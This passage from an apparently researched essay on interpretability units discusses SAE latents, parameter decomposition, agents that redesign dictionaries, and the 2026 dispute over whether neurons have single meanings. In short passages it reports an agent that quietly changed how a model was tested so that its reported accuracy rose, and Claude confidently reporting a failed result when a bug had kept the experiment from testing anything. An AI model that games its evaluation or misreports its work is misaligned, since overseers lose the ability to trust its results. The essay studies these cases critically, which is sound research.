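| Planted mechanism | The latent responds to sincere mistakes as well as planted lies | The planted mechanism is spread over several latents |
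| Simple baseline | The latent works better as a detector of fiction | None: a better probe only makes the latent less useful |
| Description length | "Fiction" fits with fewer exceptions than "deception" | Merging several latents shortens the whole account |
| Other units | They support the latent's role but suggest another name for it | They predict the effects of interventions that the latent gets wrong |
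| Auditing agent | None: a bug leaves the claim untested | None, for the same reason |

The claim also needs to specify whether the latent detects deception or controls it. If researchers suppress the latent and the model keeps lying, the latent doesn't control deception, but it may still detect it.

Some failures could come from either the label or the unit. Suppose a latent labeled "deception" is inactive on lies about money. An agent could change the label to "deception, except about money", and the new label would score better. But if a second latent is active on just those lies, a single direction that combines the two might detect both kinds of lie and let researchers predict what happens when they suppress it. That would be a reason to change the unit instead of the label, because one unit with a short label would replace two units and an exception.

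## Whether AI agents can invent new units of analysis

An agent that finds a bad latent can relabel it or combine it with another, but some faults require a bigger change. Researchers can revise their units at four levels:

| Level | What changes | Example from human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The settings of an existing dictionary design | Raising L0 so that latents mix fewer features |
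| Redesign | The dictionary's architecture or loss | Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries in larger ones |
| New kind of unit | What counts as a part of the network | Replacing neurons with latents |
| New standard | The test that decides whether a unit is good | Judging a dictionary by the network's output instead of by reconstruction error |

Tuning and redesign can reduce problems such as hedging and absorption, but the result is still a list of directions in activation space. If the network doesn't compute with such directions, only a new kind of unit will help. A new standard for judging units is necessary when the wrong units score better on the usual measures, as they do on reconstruction error when L0 is too low.

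### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Human researchers proposed a new kind of unit with parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into pieces. The method assumes that the network doesn't use all of its weights on every input. When a ReLU neuron is off, for example, the weights leading out of it have no effect on that token. The method looks for a division in which the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) demonstrated an early version on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied an improved version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a small language model.

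They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a leftover:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, from the incoming activations and writes one direction, $u_c$, to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A second network estimates how much the original network needs each piece on a given token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. To test these estimates, the team replaces $W$ with

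$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{T} + m_{\Delta}\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,\quad 0 \le m_{\Delta} \le 1$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ has to stay fully on. A piece with $g_c = 0$ can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the network's output should stay the same for every combination. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{needed}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{leftover}}$$

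The first term measures how much the output changes when an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination, and the second measures the change for random combinations. The third keeps the number of needed pieces low. The fourth penalises pieces that the network needs often, which encourages training to split up pieces that do unrelated jobs. The last keeps $\Delta$ small.

A small made-up case shows why the method tests so many combinations of pieces. Suppose a matrix passes a two-dimensional signal through unchanged, and its inputs point in one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. Minimising only the number of pieces each input needs would favour three narrow pieces, one for each direction, because each input would then need just one. But when the leftover is switched off, an input in the first direction gives an output 1.5 times too large if all three pieces are on. If only the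 needed piece and one other are on, the output points in the wrong direction. Two perpendicular pieces pass the test, although some inputs need both. The test's penalty on narrow pieces probably explains why the number of pieces in use stayed nearly constant when the team allowed more of them.

The team divided the language model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed 205 of them for an average token. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. When the team randomly weakened the unneeded pieces, the loss rose to 2.84, about what the model had reached after 27% of its training. When they kept only the needed pieces, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which is comparable to the model after 8 to 12% of its training. For the same loss, the method used fewer active parts than transcoders, but the advantage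 disappeared when the team trained both on matching objectives.

Most of the attention pieces span several heads. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two destroyed this attention in every head that had much of it.

It's less clear whether the method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared several decompositions on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. For each piece, a language model saw five examples and had to pick the one that didn't belong, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the model chose correctly 37% of the time on GPT-2, but only 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen. With pieces from Cao and colleagues' method, it chose correctly 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

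That method ties each piece of the weights to a latent that is trained alongside it and switches it on, so it partly returns to the older unit. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition under their definition, so the line between a redesign and a new kind of unit isn't sharp. They disclose that they used AI tools for feedback on the method and for help implementing it, but say that AI had no part in developing the conceptual framework.

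### Agents that search among existing units

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that can start from a request such as "find features for Spanish". It runs prompts in several languages through the model, records the activation of every latent, and groups prompts with similar activations. It then uses a statistical test to check whether each latent is more active on one group than on the others. A language model screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

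Another part of the system writes competing labels for a latent and tests each on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 that shouldn't. It then ranks the labels using seven fixed measures. A revised label beat the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent could make up to four revisions. With all four, a revision would come first 80% of the time even if the five labels were equally good and ranked at random.

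The agent can also report that a latent has no single meaning. For one latent, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored about equally well, and the agent flagged it as polysemantic. That is useful evidence against the unit, but the agent can't split the latent or train a better dictionary. People gave it the list of units, the seven measures and the thresholds, and the agent doesn't choose whether the list contains latents or neurons. Despite the word "discovery", it works at a lower level than tuning, since it leaves the dictionary unchanged.

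Stronger models will probably be better at this kind of search. In SAEScientist-Bench, where agents look for one latent per concept, Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between an agent's score and its position on a general index of AI capability. But they fixed both the concepts and the dictionary, so the benchmark can't show whether a stronger model would question either. They leave open-ended hypotheses, with no concept given in advance, to future work.

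In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their system much more freedom. Its agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, propose hypotheses, test them, check the results and revise. They can draw on a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields. They also have a library of 32 established methods for experiments. People set the research objective and the criteria for success.

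The system completed four case studies. In one, it found that a model fine-tuned only on safe answers from an unsafe model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions with images, compared with 18.3% when the safe answers came from an ordinary model. It also developed a theory of how models handle beliefs, used that theory to improve their answers, and steered scientific models towards chosen biological outcomes.

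The belief study comes closest of the four to searching for units. Suppose a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and is then given a prompt in which James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is. The system ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by their importance for each question. Switching off one head cut accuracy on the belief question from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others cut accuracy on the factual question from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief question to 100%.

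Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads". The interventions had an effect, but these figures alone would also fit a simpler account, in which one head copies the place named in the prompt and the other three resist copying it. Removing those three would then make the model answer "Los Angeles" to both questions. Under either account, the system gave a new label to attention heads, a unit researchers had already used for years. If the mechanism were spread across many heads, as the one for recent tokens was in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, a ranking of single heads would describe it badly. Mechanist checks whether a conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes, which could expose this problem.

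### Claude redesigns an SAE

Agents have gone further with SAE architecture. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin set Claude Opus 4.6 to work on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The main score was F1, which is high only if a latent is active on most occurrences of its feature and on little else. Chanin's best SAE had scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and, within another day, 0.97, with some help. The 0.97 score matched that of a classifier trained on the right answers. The average similarity between the latents and the true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

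Claude found two of the five successful changes without prompting. It took the more important one from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that Chanin hadn't known. An ordinary encoder estimates the latents in one pass. Claude's version rebuilds the activation from this estimate, measures what is missing, and passes that back through the encoder:

$$h' = h + 0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}\,(x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z)$$

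Here $h$ contains the encoder's initial values, $z$ contains the latents it keeps, and $h'$ contains the corrected values it uses to choose latents again. Two of the other three changes were already options in Chanin's code, and the third was his own idea.

Bussmann reported that his Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task with a different method. They checked whether removing each active latent would harm the reconstruction, and dropped about a third of the latents. It is less clear whether either design helps with real language models. Claude's correction seemed to break on them at its original strength of 0.3, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. He estimates that a proper test of one change can easily cost over $1,000. A commenter suspected that many such gains come from trying lots of ideas and keeping the lucky ones, and Chanin agreed that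 this had probably happened in his study too.

Even so, the agent did real redesign, and it imported an idea from a neighbouring field, which is one way people arrive at new units. But Chanin had set the kind of unit, the number of latents and the score in advance. Claude tended to build on whatever worked first and needed nudging to try something very different. Once, it confidently reported that an idea had failed when a bug had kept the experiment from testing anything.

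Agents can fall short even when people choose the question. Kirgis and others reported in July 2026 that the original authors rejected both studies that agents had run.

In the documented cases, these agents went no further than redesign, and none proposed a new kind of unit or a better standard for judging units. This is weak evidence that agents can't do more, since nobody had asked them to replace the unit. But claims that agents will correct a bad choice of units are still predictions.

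### When the old units supply the score

An agent can try thousands of ideas only if a program can score them, and most available scores assume a particular kind of unit. For example, Chanin's benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, builds its activations from features that are directions. It is meant as a minimum test, on the grounds that an SAE that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. This is sensible for comparing SAEs, but an agent that invented a good unit for curved representations would gain nothing on this benchmark, because it contains no curved representations.

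Human researchers face the same difficulty. To test whether an edit to the weights has a precise effect, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE and compared the change in a target latent with the change in all the others. Suppose, to simplify, that a piece of the weights carries out one real mechanism, and that the SAE has split its effect equally among five latents. Removing the piece changes the target by 1 and the other four by 4 in total, for a score of $1/4 = 0.25$. A search guided by this score would instead select a piece that changes the target by 1 and the others by 0.5 in total, which scores 2, even if that piece is an arbitrary slice of the mechanism.

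This bias may explain part of the difference between the two decompositions, but not all of it. The test with the out-of-place example doesn't use the separate SAE, and Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces did badly on that test too.

A score can be misleading even when the kind of unit is right. On the synthetic benchmark, Claude's encoder worked best with a single correction. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more of the variance but matched the true features less closely. Claude could see this only because the benchmark supplied the true features. They aren't known in a real language model, so an agent that maximised explained variance there would have kept the worse encoder. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same failure in the Matching Pursuit SAE, which improves reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition without learning the true features.

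### Scores based on the network's output

One reply is that agents don't need such scores, because they could be judged on how well their account predicts the network's output, including after an intervention, without reference to latents. Bushnaq and colleagues' objective tests this idea well, because its reconstruction terms compare only outputs. Optimising it produced pieces that match neither heads nor latents, so a score of this kind can lead a search away from the old units.

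Predicting the output isn't enough to pick out a unit, because treating the whole network as one part would predict everything perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by restricting each part to reading from one direction and writing to one direction, and by penalising parts that are needed often. They say they aren't confident that these are the best choices. A different definition of simplicity could lead the same search to different units.

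Someone also has to decide which interventions count. When an optimiser searched for a damaging combination of unneeded pieces, the divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks wouldn't be desirable, so the score needs a limit on which attacks it includes, and the output doesn't determine that limit.

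In deep networks, the output may also be too remote to guide the search, because a change to one matrix affects it only through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues therefore had each piece help to reproduce the output of its own matrix. Adding this local target to Bushnaq and colleagues' method raised the success rate on the odd-one-out test only from 20% to 25% on Gemma and from 22% to 24% on Qwen. The method that also tied the pieces to latents did much better. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that practical difficulties can lead researchers back to familiar units even when the score doesn't favour those units.

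Scoring units by how much they help another agent would avoid some of these choices, but the scores could provide very little guidance at first. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, current mechanistic tools don't give interpretability agents clear gains. If nearly every set of units adds nothing to an agent's performance, nearly all of them will get the same score, and the search will have little basis for choosing among them.

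Output-based scores are therefore neutral enough to compare units of different kinds, if someone has already decided what counts as simple and which interventions to allow. An agent could vary those choices too, but it would then be changing the standard for comparing units.

Such a revision would be hard to tell from cheating. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a system in which agents improve a program against a fixed score. One task was to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent also changed how the model was tested, for example by letting it answer several times and taking the majority answer. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. The instructions did not say that the test had to stay the same, and neither the scoring program nor the automatic checks detected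 the change. The researchers found it by reviewing the programs by hand.

An agent that proposed a new standard for units would also be changing the test for its own units, which would probably score higher afterwards. To check whether the new standard is better, people could keep a separate set of predictions about the original network that the agent can neither see nor edit. If units chosen under the new standard also do better on those predictions, the standard has some independent support.

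## The 2026 dispute over neurons, and whether automation exposes wrong units sooner

Cheap agents might also be the best way to remove bad units. A wrong unit often survives because nobody has run the experiment that would expose it. Suppose a latent labelled "legal terms" responds to something else in one passage out of 1,000. A person who reads 100 passages has about a 10% chance of noticing, while an agent that reads 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. Agents can also repeat old studies with better tools, or try several rival ways of dividing a network on the same task. In the earlier model of accumulating errors, these checks all raise $d$, the chance that someone catches an inherited mistake.

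Some surveys can now test every neuron in a model instead of a sample. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, researchers raised and then lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons, asking the model who it was each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 gave an identity other than an AI. The neurons behind those replies may have little to do with personas, since an equally large change to the activations in a random direction might have the same effect. But such a survey could easily include random changes for comparison.

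A dispute that began in October 2026 is a good test of this optimism, because it concerns researchers' decision to give up on the neuron as a unit, which led them to sparse dictionaries.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper about the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He later started OpenAI's project to label neurons with GPT-4, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. On 15 October he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and the rest of the field misread this neuron and others like it. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

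In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of the discovery. Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what they had in common, and saw a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

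The neuron's response to pool tables is good evidence for the new description, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect it. But the new description also has to explain the response to cat legs, which were on the list from 2020. The neuron might respond both to V shapes and to something else about cats. Researchers could test this by showing the neuron plain V shapes, cats seen from angles without a V, and cars from the side. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That would make the old description more incomplete than wrong.

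Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car signal spreads across neurons that mostly detect dogs. The original account was that later neurons recover the car signal from this combination. He now says that nothing in the network reads it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata's retraining experiments test the idea more directly. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons instead. One neuron might cover all cars, for example, where a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to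 interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with a changed architecture and the same size and training data.

This is evidence that poor architecture caused much of the mess in InceptionV1. But the evidence depends on judgements about which neurons are interpretable, and a judge who expects to find coarse concepts may be too quick to call a neuron interpretable. The comparison would be stronger if the judges didn't know the size of the network.

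Finding that neurons each have a single meaning would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network, because superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap even if every neuron has a single meaning. The essay also does not overturn the result from toy networks, where researchers chose the features and observed superposition.

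### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last have nothing obvious in common, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

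Chains like this are easy to invent. A language model asked to connect loans with ducks could go from loans to banks to river banks to ducks. If any chain of associations counts as an explanation, no neuron can be classed as an arbitrary mixture.

But recursive generalization also predicts the order of events in training. The neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", whereas arbitrary packing gives no reason to expect the middle step. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Agents could check for this pattern in thousands of neurons, using models whose developers kept copies from different stages of training. They would have to write down each chain before looking at the earlier copies.

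Some of his examples depend less on his interpretation than others. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr", but also to strings in base64 and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Decoding is a fixed procedure, so he could hardly have imagined this result. He describes another neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. That may be correct, but a description like this can be made to fit many more passages.

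### The share of neurons with one job

Many recent language models use a more complicated neuron than the ReLU, called SwiGLU. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A neuron's activation $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two ends, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles mainly do one job, though many also do a few smaller, similar ones. About 7% do two related jobs, and the audits left 2 to 4% unexplained.

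The share of whole neurons with one job must be lower than the 90% of poles that have one main job. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of neurons, and the two jobs could still be unrelated.

Cammarata lists many cautions about the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also made mistakes. It examined only the preceding text, so it missed that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". It reported that the neuron had unrelated jobs, making the neuron look more mixed than it was.

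He also went back to GPT-2 XL, whose 307,200 neurons GPT-4 had labelled in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, he finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023 the figure was 1.7%. The network is the same and sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the change must come from better tools or a different standard.

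As thezvi points out, the older and newer percentages do not measure the same thing. The 2023 project scored labels by simulation, and the 1.7% came from its most generous measure. Grading the new labels with the old simulation score would show how much of the improvement comes from the tools, and agents make this kind of repetition easy.

### A fairer comparison with latents

Neurons had already done better than expected in January 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier circuit studies had compared SAE latents with the wrong baseline. Those studies had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the activations of many neurons. Arora and Wu, who also worked on ADAG, used the activations of the individual neurons instead.

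Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the strength of the preference for the correct verb. The team ranked the units by their estimated influence on $m$, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

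where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the opposite test, in which they averaged only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

The team chose the circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With the usual method of estimating influence, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The team then switched to RelP, a method that uses a linear approximation of the network around each input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the gap to the SAEs closed, even though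 the SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

The team found small sets of neurons for steps in answering questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as identifying the city's state. Changing these neurons changed the answer. A neuron circuit uses the network's own MLPs, so it has no transcoder error. But RelP holds attention patterns fixed when it estimates influence, as attribution graphs do, so it has the same difficulty explaining why the network moved information between tokens.

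Arora and colleagues showed that a faulty baseline had made neurons look worse than they were. But sentences about parents and athletes cover a tiny part of what the model does, and a circuit can be small even if its neurons have more than one meaning. A neuron that helps with plural verbs, for example, could do something different in a cooking recipe.

### Sparsity and modes in the companion paper

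Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. The paper begins with three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. The meaningful units might have been clusters of neurons, directions or curved shapes. Neurons might have reached extreme values on inputs that no short description could cover. Or descriptions might have been too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron activates.

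They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

This result is substantial because, if activations followed a bell curve around zero, the weakest 92.2% would carry about 62% of the total squared length, and removing them should do much more harm than it did. Other evidence suggests that influence is more concentrated than activity. The exploratory post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that neurons in Gemma-2-2B were active above a threshold on 10 to 25% of tokens, which is not rare. It also reports that the most influential neurons behaved in a more orderly way.

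A 2.9% rise in average loss could still hide an important effect. When both sums in a SwiGLU neuron are negative, the activation is positive but usually small, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. The companion paper has a section on restoring reasoning with these "double-negative" activations, so at least some of them seem important despite being small.

Next, Tigges and colleagues examined what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, and they call the result a subcircuit. They then clustered each neuron's subcircuits into modes, each representing one computational role. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) had used a similar idea to split polysemantic neurons by the circuits they belong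 to.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the others. This evidence is harder to skew with a clever description than a list of activating passages is, because the clustering uses connections inside the network. If cats and cars activate a neuron through the same earlier neurons and affect the same later ones, it is reasonable to say the neuron does one job, but finding a phrase that covers both doesn't change which connections they use.

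However, a more lenient clustering setting will merge more subcircuits into one mode. Each subcircuit also consists of neurons, so an error in treating neurons as units would carry over to the subcircuits. The paper includes a check on both problems, a comparison with random directions, each of which combines many neurons. If random directions also had one dominant mode under the same settings, we would learn little about neurons from finding a dominant mode in them. A large difference would be good evidence that the neuron axes are special, but it wouldn't show that neurons are better units than latents or pieces of the weights.

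### Four tests of the agents' descriptions

Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them in words. Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to a judge model and tested them in four ways:

| Test | What the description has to support |
|---|---|
| Detection | Telling passages that activate the neuron from random text |
| Mode classification | Telling the neuron's modes apart |
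| Simulation | Predicting the activation token by token, well enough to stand in for the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Writing new text that activates the neuron |

Detection was 95% accurate, but a description that is too broad can still do well because random text is easy to rule out, as it was for the labels of latents.

The simulation test is more demanding than it was in 2023 because the score depends on how the simulated activations affect the network. Researchers switch a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the simulated activations in its place. In the range of strong activations, the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If switching the neuron off does 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 are repairable, the simulation repairs about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. Errors lower this score more on tokens where the neuron matters, as they should.

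In the last test, the judge used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The judge would be unlikely to manage this with a label that only listed the examples an agent had seen. These results address the team's third worry fairly well, at least for strong activations.

### What "one meaning" requires

The essay and the companion paper use slightly different standards. Cammarata's audit counts poles with one main job. Tigges and colleagues treat computational roles as primary and similarity of meaning as secondary. They also accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few roles.

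*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use for a single meaning. A unit can pass one and fail another, as the "do it yourself" neuron illustrates:

| Criterion | Does the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" pass? |
|---|---|
| It activates on a coherent set of inputs | Doubtful, since the first and last share neither spelling nor meaning |
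| It reliably detects one concept | No, if the concept is do-it-yourself, because "iy" occurs in other words |
| A short description covers its behaviour | Yes |
| It plays a single causal role | Only if later neurons use all three in the same way |
| Splitting it further gains nothing | Only if separate units for spelling and meaning would not explain the network better |

The paper argues that only versions of the last two criteria define a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide inconclusive evidence of a single meaning, or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

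According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Under the stricter definition, he has a strong case against the essay. When a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata recommends treating them as one group, on the grounds that the network treats them as similar. That claim needs to be tested, and it could be true of some neurons but not others.

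The companion paper's modes bear directly on the fourth criterion and may count against the neuron on the fifth. If someone can predict the network better by treating the Colorado and tornado modes separately, the mode is a better unit than the neuron. This would make little difference for most neurons, which have one dominant mode. The others would each contain several units, and researchers would again need a method to separate them.

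### Would an agent ever report a mixture?

An agent told to find what a neuron's activating passages have in common will nearly always report something. Cammarata recommends describing a neuron without using groups of nouns, which helps reveal shapes and poses that a list of objects would hide. This approach also pushes the description towards abstractions, some of which are broad enough to cover almost anything.

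A wrong description can also pass by luck if there are enough attempts. Suppose a neuron is an arbitrary mixture, and each attempt at a unifying description has a 5% chance of passing a test anyway. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Testing the final description once on new data removes most of this effect.

The companion paper's tests make it hard for an empty description to pass, but they don't require an agent to distinguish one function from two. For example, suppose a neuron responds to both Norwegian and chess. "Norwegian or chess" is an accurate description, so it should do well on detection and simulation. A judge could pass input synthesis with a text full of chess openings, without mentioning Norway. Only the modes could show that the neuron has two functions, and they come from the connections, which the agent's wording can't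 change.

Researchers could measure the tendency to unify by planting mixtures. They would add up the activations of two neurons with well-understood, unrelated jobs, present the sum to the agent as a single neuron, and count how often it reports one main job. Call that share $u$, and let $s$ be the true share of poles with one job. If the agent always recognises those correctly, the share it reports is

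$$o = s + (1-s)\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{o-u}{1-u}$$

If the reported share of poles with one job is 90% and the agent unified 10% of the planted mixtures ($u$ = 10%), the true share would be 89%. With a $u$ of 50%, the true share would fall to 80%, and with a $u$ of 80%, it would fall to 50%. At 90%, the audit would provide no evidence that any pole has one job. Real mixtures may be subtler than planted ones, in which case $u$ would be higher for them.

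### From neurons to behaviour

Other critics question how much it would help even if most neurons were readable. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

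Potts was responding to the essay three weeks before the companion paper appeared. The paper's experiments offer much more than a hunch, so the first half of his complaint is now much weaker. The second half remains. Hilton's figure is compatible with a high share of readable neurons because it measures something else. Someone could know the main job of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to say how they combine to produce one answer. If the 200 neurons in the grammar circuit were typical of the audit, about 20 would lack a single main job, and labels for the other 180 would not explain how the neurons interact.

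Nanda's worry about completeness is the most important of these objections for safety. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, and neither would raise suspicion. Cammarata acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

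Automation helps less with combinations than with single neurons. The 442,368 neurons in the persona survey form about 98 billion pairs. Testing every pair with each neuron pushed up or down would take about 390 billion replies, compared with fewer than a million for single neurons, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons. Agents would have to choose which combinations to test, for instance by following the strongest connections in a circuit, which again raises the question of what they would overlook.

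Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. This hope is reasonable, and he calls its strongest version highly speculative. The same constraints can also spread an error, since an agent that reads a wrong label will interpret the neighbouring neurons to fit it.

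### How the mistake came to light

If Cammarata is right about the V shape, a person, not automation, found the mistake by looking again at a picture that had been available for years. Large-scale automation had arguably made matters worse. According to IBTimes UK, the low score from the 2023 project strengthened the belief that models pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. But much of that low score may have come from weak labels rather than from the neurons themselves.

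If he is wrong, the 2026 audits are the misleading ones, and the agents have found common themes in mixtures. Both surveys may also be accurate by their own standards, since one requires precise prediction of activations and the other a recognisable main job. The number of neurons surveyed does not settle the question in any of these cases. The retraining experiment, the corrected baseline in the grammar circuits and the subcircuits provide better evidence, because in each of them neurons could have done badly for reasons that no label would fix.

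Agents did make the later work practical. People would need a very long time to run experiments on each neuron in a model this size, and agents can repeat the procedure on random directions or another model. Much of the evidence for clean neurons still comes from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability products, and its researchers chose the definitions of a mode and a main job. Qwen's weights are public, so another group could have different agents describe the same neurons, with planted mixtures hidden among them.
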